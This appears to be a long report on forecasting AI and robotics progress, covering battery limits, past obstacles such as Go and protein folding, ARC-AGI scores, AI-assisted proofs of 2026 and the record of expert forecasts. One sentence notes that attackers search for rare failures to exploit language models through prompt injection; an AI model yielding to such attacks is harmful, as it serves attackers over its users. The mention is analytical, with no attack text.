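Chemistry limits how much energy a battery can store per kilogram. The ceiling is the electric charge that moves, multiplied by the voltage and divided by the mass of the reacting materials. In a common type of lithium-ion cell, one lithium atom moves for every six carbon atoms in one electrode and one unit of metal oxide in the other. A mole of this combination weighs about 0.169 kilograms and delivers 96,485 coulombs at about 3.7 volts:

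96,485 × 3.7 ÷ 0.169 ≈ 2.1 million joules per kilogram, or about 590 watt-hours

Good cells now store roughly 250 to 300 watt-hours per kilogram. The casing and other inactive parts add weight, and removing all the lithium would damage the electrode. The table shows what this means for a walking robot assumed to carry 10 kilograms of cells and use 500 watts on average.

| Cells | Watt-hours per kilogram | Working time |
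|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion today | 250 | 5 hours |
| Lithium-ion, theoretical ceiling | 590 | 12 hours |
| Lithium-sulphur, theoretical ceiling | 2,600 | 52 hours |

Patents suggest that battery performance in general doubles every five years. If storage per kilogram improved at that rate, lithium-ion cells would reach their upper limit in about six years. Practical cells will store less than that limit, so robots that need to run much longer between charges will need a different battery chemistry or lower energy consumption.

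Power consumption has more room to improve. Moving at a steady speed over level ground takes no energy in principle, so a walking robot spends its power on losses in its motors, gears and footfalls, and on its computers. Halving the 500 watts would double the working time per charge. A robot that swaps its own battery in a few minutes can work around the clock, so battery chemistry limits how long it runs between charges much more than how long it works in a day.

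### Worst cases and useful performance

Turing's proof, Rice's theorem and the proof by Xu and colleagues show that hard cases exist, but not that they will come up in practice. Xu and colleagues also discuss satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ choices, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method works for every formula. Yet chip designers routinely solve such problems with many thousands of variables, because their formulas have structure that the hardest ones lack. Landauer's limit, by contrast, applies to every bit that a machine erases.

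The low error probability that Suzuki and colleagues proved possible would offer little protection against prompt injection, because attackers search for rare failures and reuse them.

Human abilities show that physics permits solutions to many unsolved problems in robotics. A human hand can button a shirt or find a key in a pocket, and the brain that controls it runs on about 20 watts. But people can't forecast a particular storm two months ahead, so their abilities give no reason to expect that a machine could. Nor do they show that a robot made of different materials could do everything a person can. A person can walk all day partly because body fat stores about 40 times as much energy per kilogram as a lithium-ion cell. Skin and tendons also repair themselves. A robot hand that can't do this could match human dexterity and still wear out before it had paid for itself.

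## Obstacles that fell and obstacles that lasted

Mathematics and physics rule out very little of what AI and robotics still lack. For most open problems, the only evidence that they will last is expert judgement, which has a mixed record.

### Single-layer networks and machine translation

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved limits on what the simplest neural networks can do. A single-layer network multiplies each input by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, θ. It cannot compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input alone must give 1, so each weight must exceed θ. With neither input on, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ cannot be negative. The two weights then add up to more than θ, so the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

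Minsky and Papert knew that a second layer removes the problem. But nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers, and Minsky and Papert guessed that extending their work to such networks would be "sterile". Seventeen years later, in 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributes to the error, could train these networks. Larger networks did not overtake other methods of labelling images until 2012. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks counts sixty years of research behind today's language models and recalls that people declared the approach dead many times.

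Machine translation had a similar setback. In 1960, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that a computer could never translate "the box was in the pen" reliably, because it would have to know that boxes fit into playpens but not writing pens. In 1966, ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no predictable prospect of a useful system.

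A Canadian system was translating weather forecasts by 1977, but it worked only because forecasts use few words in few patterns. Progress on general text came around 1990, when IBM researchers estimated translation probabilities from the English and French records of Canada's parliament. Google began offering free translation of ordinary web pages in 2006 and switched to neural networks in 2016. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but he did not foresee that a program could learn much of that knowledge from text.

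### Go and protein structure

After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that computers might need another hundred years to win at Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, so looking ten moves ahead means considering about 10²⁴ sequences in Go, instead of 3 × 10¹⁵ in chess. Also, nobody could write a good formula for judging a Go position.

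From 2006, Go programs judged positions by playing many partly random games from them to the end. By 2013 the best programs could beat professionals with a four-stone head start. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, in 2016. AlphaGo had learned to judge positions from human games, but its successor a year later learned only by playing against itself, so human games had been helpful but not necessary.

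The biologist Cyrus Levinthal made a similar calculation for proteins in 1969. A typical protein chain could in principle fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to try. Since 1994, a contest held every two years has compared predicted shapes with unpublished laboratory results. On the hardest proteins, the best score stayed around 40 out of 100 for the decade up to 2016. It rose to about 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020, both times with versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold.

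AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had published over five decades, and from related proteins, in which parts that touch tend to mutate together. This let it predict a protein's final shape without searching through the possible shapes. It does not predict how the chain folds into that shape, which was also part of the original problem. In both cases, the number of possibilities was a poor guide to difficulty, because it measures only how long a blind search would take.

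### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then at Google, designed the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system works out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In 2024, he argued that making language models larger would not be enough to solve it. That version lasted five years, until OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored over 75% in December 2024. AI systems beat later versions much faster.

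| Version | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games), standard set-up | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | – | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026), then 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 6 months from launch to 99.9% |

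Smaller models also made progress on ARC-AGI-2. In the yearly contest, where programs run offline on limited hardware, the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Another entry scored 87.22% on the public ranking using an openly available model and four modest graphics processors for twelve hours (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough.

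For ARC-AGI-3, part of the obstacle was the test's set-up. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the adapted set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up, depending on how much it reasoned, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. The models themselves also improved, as scores in the standard set-up rose from under 1% to 70.3%.

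ARC Prize had expected a more specific obstacle, that even models able to finish the games would need many more actions than people. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra in the adapted set-up used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

### The proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. The hypothesis states that every zero of this function, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. It implies that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x × ln x of a standard estimate.

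In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Howlett reports in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude soon stopped and worked on a related question instead. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros the hypothesis concerns have a real part of ½, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2% after 650 failed ideas. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was impressed but saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself.

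A hundred days later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. Maynard may well have been right about the approaches he was discussing. Other experts had also expected a longer wait. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao of UCLA had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Tao had earlier said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

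The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified it within a day:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
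3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the vetted statement.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof of their own reliability.

People still trust the argument much more than they understand it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove in ordinary mathematical language. So it is too early to say whether the decisive step was the kind of new mathematics that Tao expected. Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, the problem would soon have been solved without AI anyway.

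The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, says roughly that a wave can be extremely concentrated only for a very short time. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and the company had a version of the proof in Lean the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the key to the proof was a new auxiliary equation.

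OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced another result at the same time, the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane proposed around 2000 that the time needed to solve the hardest logical satisfiability problems must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had assumed this hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Those arguments must now be re-examined, although the disproof does not by itself provide fast practical methods. The hypothesis could be disproved because it was only a conjecture, unlike Turing's theorem, which has been proved.

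Computing power partly explains the 2026 results. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, at a cost of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, who had been doing related work with Alpöge, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from them. The answer affects how much of the result computing power explains, as well as who deserves credit, because a search is much easier once someone has found the right direction. Special mathematical training was not always necessary, since OpenAI used a general-purpose model in May to disprove the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946.

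### Obstacles that lasted

In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that programs that worked in simplified laboratory settings would fail in real ones because the number of possibilities grows explosively. He defended this view that year in a BBC debate titled "The general purpose robot is a mirage". His conclusion has held for 53 years, since no robot can yet do the housework in an ordinary home. But his explanation now looks weaker, because AI has mastered Go and learned to predict protein structures despite the same explosive growth. The remaining difficulty comes more from physical contact with objects and the variety of homes than from the number of possibilities.

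In 1988, Hans Moravec argued that perception and movement would be harder to automate than reasoning. His argument was wrong about recognising objects and walking, but it is still right about general-purpose robot hands.

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane named driving as an obstacle in *The New Division of Labor* (2004) because they thought a left turn across oncoming traffic involved too many factors for anyone to write down the rules. Google's cars were driving themselves on public roads by 2010, partly because their software could learn from examples instead of following only written rules. But no car can yet drive everywhere without human help. Waymo, for example, limits its cars to chosen service areas and employs remote staff to assist them.

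### Duration and cause

The table counts from the year in which someone named the obstacle or posed the problem.

| Obstacle | Named | Fell | Lasted | Main cause of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training beyond single-layer networks | 1969 | 1986 | 17 years | New method |
| Useful translation of general text | 1966 | 2006 | 40 years | New data and method, more computation |
| Go | 1997 | 2016 | 19 years | New method, more computation |
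| Protein structure | 1969 | 2020 | 51 years | New data and method; narrower task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 2026 | 1.5 years | Better models, many small improvements |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | 2026 | 0.5 years | Better models; changed set-up |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | 2026 | 35 years | New method found by AI |
| Exponential time hypothesis | About 2000 | 2026 | About 26 years | New method found by AI |
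| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 2026 | 167 years | New method found with AI |
| General-purpose robot hands | 1988 | – | 38 years so far | – |
| Household robots | 1973 | – | 53 years so far | – |
| Driving anywhere without help | 2004 | – | 22 years so far | Solved only for a narrower task |

More computation alone did not solve any of these problems, although several of the new methods would have been useless without it.

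How long an obstacle had lasted did not show whether it was about to fall. At the start of 2015, eight of the obstacles in the table were open, including Go, protein structure and the Riemann hypothesis. Five have fallen since, and all five had been open longer than the problem of driving. Recent progress was not a reliable sign either. The head start that Go programs needed had been shrinking for years, but scores for predicting protein structure had been flat for a decade before they jumped. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) also found that scores on some AI benchmarks rose steadily, some stalled for good, and others stalled and then jumped.

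The clearest difference visible beforehand was how much harm a failed attempt would do. A Go program can lose millions of practice games, and someone looking for a proof needs only one that works. If each of 10,000 independent agents had one chance in a thousand of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.995%. Agents based on the same model are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the advantage of making many attempts is still large. But a robotaxi service that failed on one trip in a thousand would fail 500 times a week at Waymo's present scale.

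The obstacles that researchers overcame also came with either plentiful data, such as published protein structures and records of parliamentary debates, or a rule that a computer could use to score new attempts. Robots had no comparable supply of data on touch, and people could have noticed this gap decades ago.

This difference is not the same as the one between digital and physical problems. Walking is physical, but simulation let robots fall repeatedly without damage. Altered images that fool neural networks are digital, and attackers have kept finding new ones since 2013. Translation does not fit the pattern, because every sentence counts and no program can judge quality perfectly, but readers tolerate errors. The comparison is also weaker than twelve cases suggest. Two of the three lasting obstacles overlap, since a household robot needs good hands, and it is easy to find a distinguishing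 feature once the outcome is known.

### How long benchmarks and conjectures last

Larger collections of benchmarks avoid some of the problems of hand-picked cases. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks. They measured saturation with the index e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's estimated statistical error. The index is close to 1 when the leading models are indistinguishable. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, it was at least 0.7, the level the researchers count as high saturation.

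Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. If benchmarks had kept saturating at the younger group's rate, at least three-quarters of the older group would have been saturated. Some tests may be durable, and those written by experts resisted saturation better than others of the same age. But the researchers favoured benchmarks that companies still report, and companies have little reason to report one that no longer separates their models, so saturated older benchmarks may be missing from the sample. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though only four benchmarks had secret questions.

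The index also cannot distinguish a solved benchmark from one on which progress has stopped, because five models that all score 5% are as hard to tell apart as five that all score 95%. Benchmarks that have lasted can also fall abruptly. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as a test that had remained difficult despite long exposure, but by the end of the year a leading model had scored 95.8% on the test's second version.

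Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* examined conjectures listed on Wikipedia in 2014, with their status updated in 2020. The share still unsolved fell exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being settled in any ten years, however old it is. About 37% would stay unsolved for 167 years, as the Riemann hypothesis has, so its survival is not unusual.

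Mathematics no longer follows that rate. The seven Millennium Prize problems are a fair test because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000, long before anyone knew which ones AI would solve. Six were open at the start of 2026, and two of them, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, were then solved within three months of each other. If each problem had a half-life of 117 years and was solved independently of the others, the chance of two or more being solved in a given year would be about one in 2,000.

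### Biases in the comparison

People remember a famous expert's failed prediction better than a correct one, so Hut's prediction that Go would take a hundred years is better known than Lighthill's prediction about robots, which held for fifty years. Failed attempts to solve problems also get little attention. OpenAI tried its model on all the Millennium problems it believed to be open in September 2026, and the headlines were about the one it solved.

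Bergal's data may be biased by which old conjectures people remember. The true half-life is longer than 117 years if people mainly remember conjectures that were solved, and shorter if they mainly remember ones that stayed unsolved.

The definition of a solution can also change. Machine translation remained unsolved for 11 years if translating weather forecasts counts as a solution, and for 40 if only translating general text does. Household robots arrived in 2002 if a robot vacuum cleaner counts. To guard against this, ARC Prize stated when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence. But people often decide only after a machine succeeds that the task never needed much intelligence.

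Obstacles that are still open will also last longer than they have so far. The nine solved ones in the table lasted a median of 26 years. Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts an open problem as having lasted at least until now instead of leaving it out. Applying it to all twelve cases raises the median to 35 years. The correction cannot help with the newest obstacles, such as those researchers first named this year, because they have no record yet.

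A pessimistic review can make an obstacle last longer. The US government cut most of its funding for machine translation after the ALPAC report, and Britain cut funding for AI research after Lighthill's review. Some obstacles in the table may therefore have lasted as long as they did partly because few people were working on them.

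## Expert forecasts and how they turned out

Surveys record many forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so they avoid the bias towards memorable predictions, such as Hut's about Go. This makes them a fairer test of whether experts can predict which fields will progress quickly and which slowly.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 people took part, a response rate of 21%. The 2022 survey had 738 participants (17%). The 2023 survey had 2,778 and covered six conferences and journals instead of two. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the surveys, listed no newer survey on its blog in January 2026.

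For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked survey participants in 2023 when each of 39 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each participant considered four tasks and gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

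Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the median forecasts for each task from the 2016 and 2022 survey participants, given as the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of being able to do it. The table compares some of these forecasts with what happened.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
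| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | Reliable on many garments by mid-2026, but still slow |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026, judging by harder results |
| Find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Major proofs in 2026, mostly of conjectures that people had posed |

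The 2016 forecasts looked good at first. Levermore (2023) graded them with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The experts scored 0.21, compared with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always answers 50%.

But AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by then, so a forecaster who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. That forecaster would have needed to know how many milestones AI would reach, but not which ones. The experts did know something about the order, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly swapped the dates between milestones. His method rounds their probabilities down, which probably makes their forecasts look slightly worse than they were. He judged that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in writing and coding,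 and more slowly in games and robotics.

The 2022 forecasts were much worse. By 2023, Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached, all earlier than the experts expected. AI had reached some of them before the survey, including the one for poker. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five others, which the experts had expected to take four to ten years. The correlation between the order the experts expected and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

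Alexander suspects that many participants base their answers on how hard a task sounds. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. If people always say that a hard-sounding task is six years away, they will look accurate if they happen to be surveyed six years before it is solved.

The 2023 survey directly tests whether experts can predict which fields will advance fastest. Participants expected robots to fold laundry and assemble any LEGO set before AI could match the best Putnam contestants or repair a security flaw in widely used software. Since then, progress has been faster in mathematics and software security than in robotics. Participants also did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics without human input until after 2047. In 2026, AI solved two Millennium Prize problems, although a mathematician guided the work on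 the Riemann hypothesis.

The surveys' longest-range forecasts depend heavily on wording. In 2023, participants gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same. On the question about tasks, participants asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that put it 34 years away. Only 7.6% of participants had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive.

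### Expert panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects and others "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that now have answers.

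| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance | 2.3% chance | Yes, July 2025 |
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% chance | 9.3% chance | Happened |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% chance | 7.2% chance | Happened |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% chance | 20.1% chance | Happened |
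| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend formula.

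The institute has since started a monthly panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters. In 2025, its experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 20%, according to Aigazine, and it happened in 2026.

AI reached one of the panel's shorter-term forecasts even faster, and almost reached another. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. But the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved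 three.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April 2026, in which the institute asked experts what length of task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The paper also reports that the experts' median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work was 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

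### Forecasting the time horizon

People who follow AI closely have also guessed too low, though by less. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours.

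In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

By November the horizon was about 40 hours, or one working week. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be roughly 50 hours at the end of December. Her original forecast would then be about half the actual figure and her corrected forecast about twice it, so each would be off by three to four months of growth. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to longer tasks by November, but it suggests that a forecaster who has just underestimated progress can overcorrect.

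In an informal poll quoted in *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, METR staff put the chance of a time horizon above 32 hours by the end of 2026 at 29%. Only ten people answered, so the poll is weak evidence of what METR's staff as a whole expected. Other close observers had overestimated progress in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would soon automate AI research, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast.

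### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In January 2026, he judged that they had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. In mid-2026, he settled seven more predictions before their dates had arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

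| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right: large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 at the earliest | Right, settled early |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 at the earliest | Right, settled early |
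| A robot that carries parcels from van to hallway, in use | 2028 at the earliest | Right, settled early |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city | 2032 at the earliest | Disputed: a similar service arrived eight years early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |

Most of his predictions say "no earlier than", so only an early arrival can prove them wrong. If robots first carry parcels into houses in 2090, his prediction of "2028 at the earliest" will still count as right. His record is therefore good evidence that many companies were too optimistic in 2018, but weak evidence that he can tell when something will arrive. His predictions with a latest date are a harder test, and he got one of them wrong when he predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026.

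One of his early verdicts also looks premature. He assumed Waymo would have ten cities by the end of 2026 and concluded that it could not reach 50 in 2027. It had 15 by October, and the number had been doubling every six months. At that pace, it would pass 50 before the end of 2027. The pace may well slow, but the prediction is still undecided.

Brooks argues that Waymo's service does not count as the driverless taxi he predicted, because people help the cars remotely. In calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News discussion, one reader called this "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported only about one disengagement per 10,000 miles in 2024. Another replied that remote help does not count as a disengagement.

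Newer California data show that the cars stop and get remote help about once every 200 miles, or once every ten hours at 20 miles an hour. Brooks had relayed a belief that they needed help every few miles. The cars easily pass the test set by the critic, who had said that needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would disqualify them. They still fail Brooks's stricter test, which allows no human help.

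The same reader objected to Brooks's verdict that nobody had demonstrated a robot able to get around a cluttered home. Brooks excludes small four-legged robots, partly because they are unsafe near children and cannot do anything useful in a home. His original prediction did not mention safety or usefulness. His defenders answer that such robots scramble over clutter instead of going around it.

A similar dispute is likely over Brooks's forecast that robots' dexterity will remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036, because he has not defined "far below" with a test or a number. In January 2026, he reported that suction grippers had improved a lot since 2018, but that hands with jointed fingers had progressed very slowly.

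### Four time scales

Brooks thinks many bad forecasts come from confusing four processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | Usual duration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10–20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks took about 60 years to lead to today's language models |
| Publicity | Can take less than a year | Advertisements for AI agents spread across San Francisco's buses between mid-2025 and 2026 |
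| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | The Unix operating system dates from 1969, but Microsoft adopted its free relative Linux only in 2012 |
| Economic change | More than 50 years of use at scale | Electricity in homes, container shipping |

Once a technology works in the laboratory, improvements may follow every six months or so. People who see only this phase may expect factories and households to change as quickly.

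When a reader suggested that these periods are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples. His own reviews contain a partial exception, the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which he had not foreseen. Total launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, from 46 to 582. AI software can also spread through computers that people already own. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI went from reviewing about a fifth of code changes to most of them in just over two years, though this is only one company, and it was willing to adopt AI.

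Brooks and the surveyed researchers can give very different dates without contradicting each other, because Grace and colleagues ask when a leading laboratory could do something, while Brooks mostly predicts when people will be able to buy or use it.

### Promises by car and robot makers

Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that industry executives made around 2017 about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. More recent promises have a mixed record.

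| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla: 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Reduced within a month to doubling a fleet of 30 |
| Tesla: robotaxis in six more cities | End of 2025 | None, by Brooks's account |
| Waymo: service in Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Kept |
| Waymo: five more US cities | 2026 | Ten more by October |
| Waymo: a million rides a week | End of 2026 | Just over half a million in November |

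Waymo's forecasts have been reliable for openings in new cities but too optimistic for ridership, which a company has less control over.

The boldest forecasts for humanoid robots are not due yet. The chief executive of one maker expects them to be in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Bank of America forecasts worldwide shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 (Fortune, 2026). If shipments grow at a steady rate in between, they will total about 2.4 million over the five years. Even if all of those robots went to US homes, fewer than 2% of households would have one. The bank's forecast may itself be too high, because 90,000 is more than five times the number made in 2025.

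### Do the errors run in opposite directions?

Expert panels have clearly underestimated progress in AI software since 2022. Different groups have made this error, on different kinds of task and in forecasts covering about a year to several years. But the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to master Angry Birds and the strategy game StarCraft sooner than it did.

The evidence that experts overestimate machines is much weaker. Only three of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey need a robot body, and laundry was the only one of these with a median date before 2026. The two climate technologies in the 2022 tournament are hardware but not robots. The failed promises about cars came from companies that gain investors and customers by naming early dates. All 18 failures also concern a single technology, so they amount to far fewer than 18 independent tests.

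Other forecasts were too pessimistic. A service much like the one Brooks expected in 2032 was running in San Francisco by 2024, and Holson underestimated how many household chores robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

In the tournament, four AI results came in above expectations and two hardware results came in below. If the direction of each error were a coin toss, this pattern would have a one in 64 chance. But the same improvements in language models raised all four AI results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

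Another difference is that the AI questions were about what a system could do in a test, while the hardware questions were about price and quantity. Forecasters may underestimate capability and overestimate deployment, whatever the technology. To tell whether the errors came from the type of technology or the type of question, the same panel would have to forecast test results and sales for both software and robots.

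## How to judge whether a bottleneck will be overcome within ten years

Expert forecasts and extrapolated trends are both sometimes wrong, so it is safer to use them together. A trend alone does not show whether its cause will last. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond, who give this example, still recommend using expert opinion alongside trends.

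A forecaster first has to decide exactly what would count as solving the problem and find out which part of the system is preventing a solution. Nine questions can then help the forecaster organise the evidence.

### Finding the part that lags

In *Networks of Power*, his history of electricity systems, the historian Thomas P. Hughes called a part that holds back the rest of a system a "reverse salient". The military term means a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind and slows the whole attack. Rough Type's *Reverse salients* explains that progress stalls until someone fixes the lagging part, then resumes until another part lags.

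Engineers may overcome a bottleneck by replacing a part instead of improving it, so a forecaster who tracks only improvements to the part may miss the solution. O'Reilly's *157 Reverse Salient* gives the example of direct current. Early power companies could not send it over long distances, and the industry largely switched to alternating current. Aircraft landing gear was a reverse salient in the early 1930s because wheels hanging below the aircraft caused drag. Jack Northrop enclosed the wheels in streamlined sheathing. But the O-ring, a simple rubber seal, helped make retractable gear practical, and manufacturers routinely installed it by the end of the decade, according to strategy+business.

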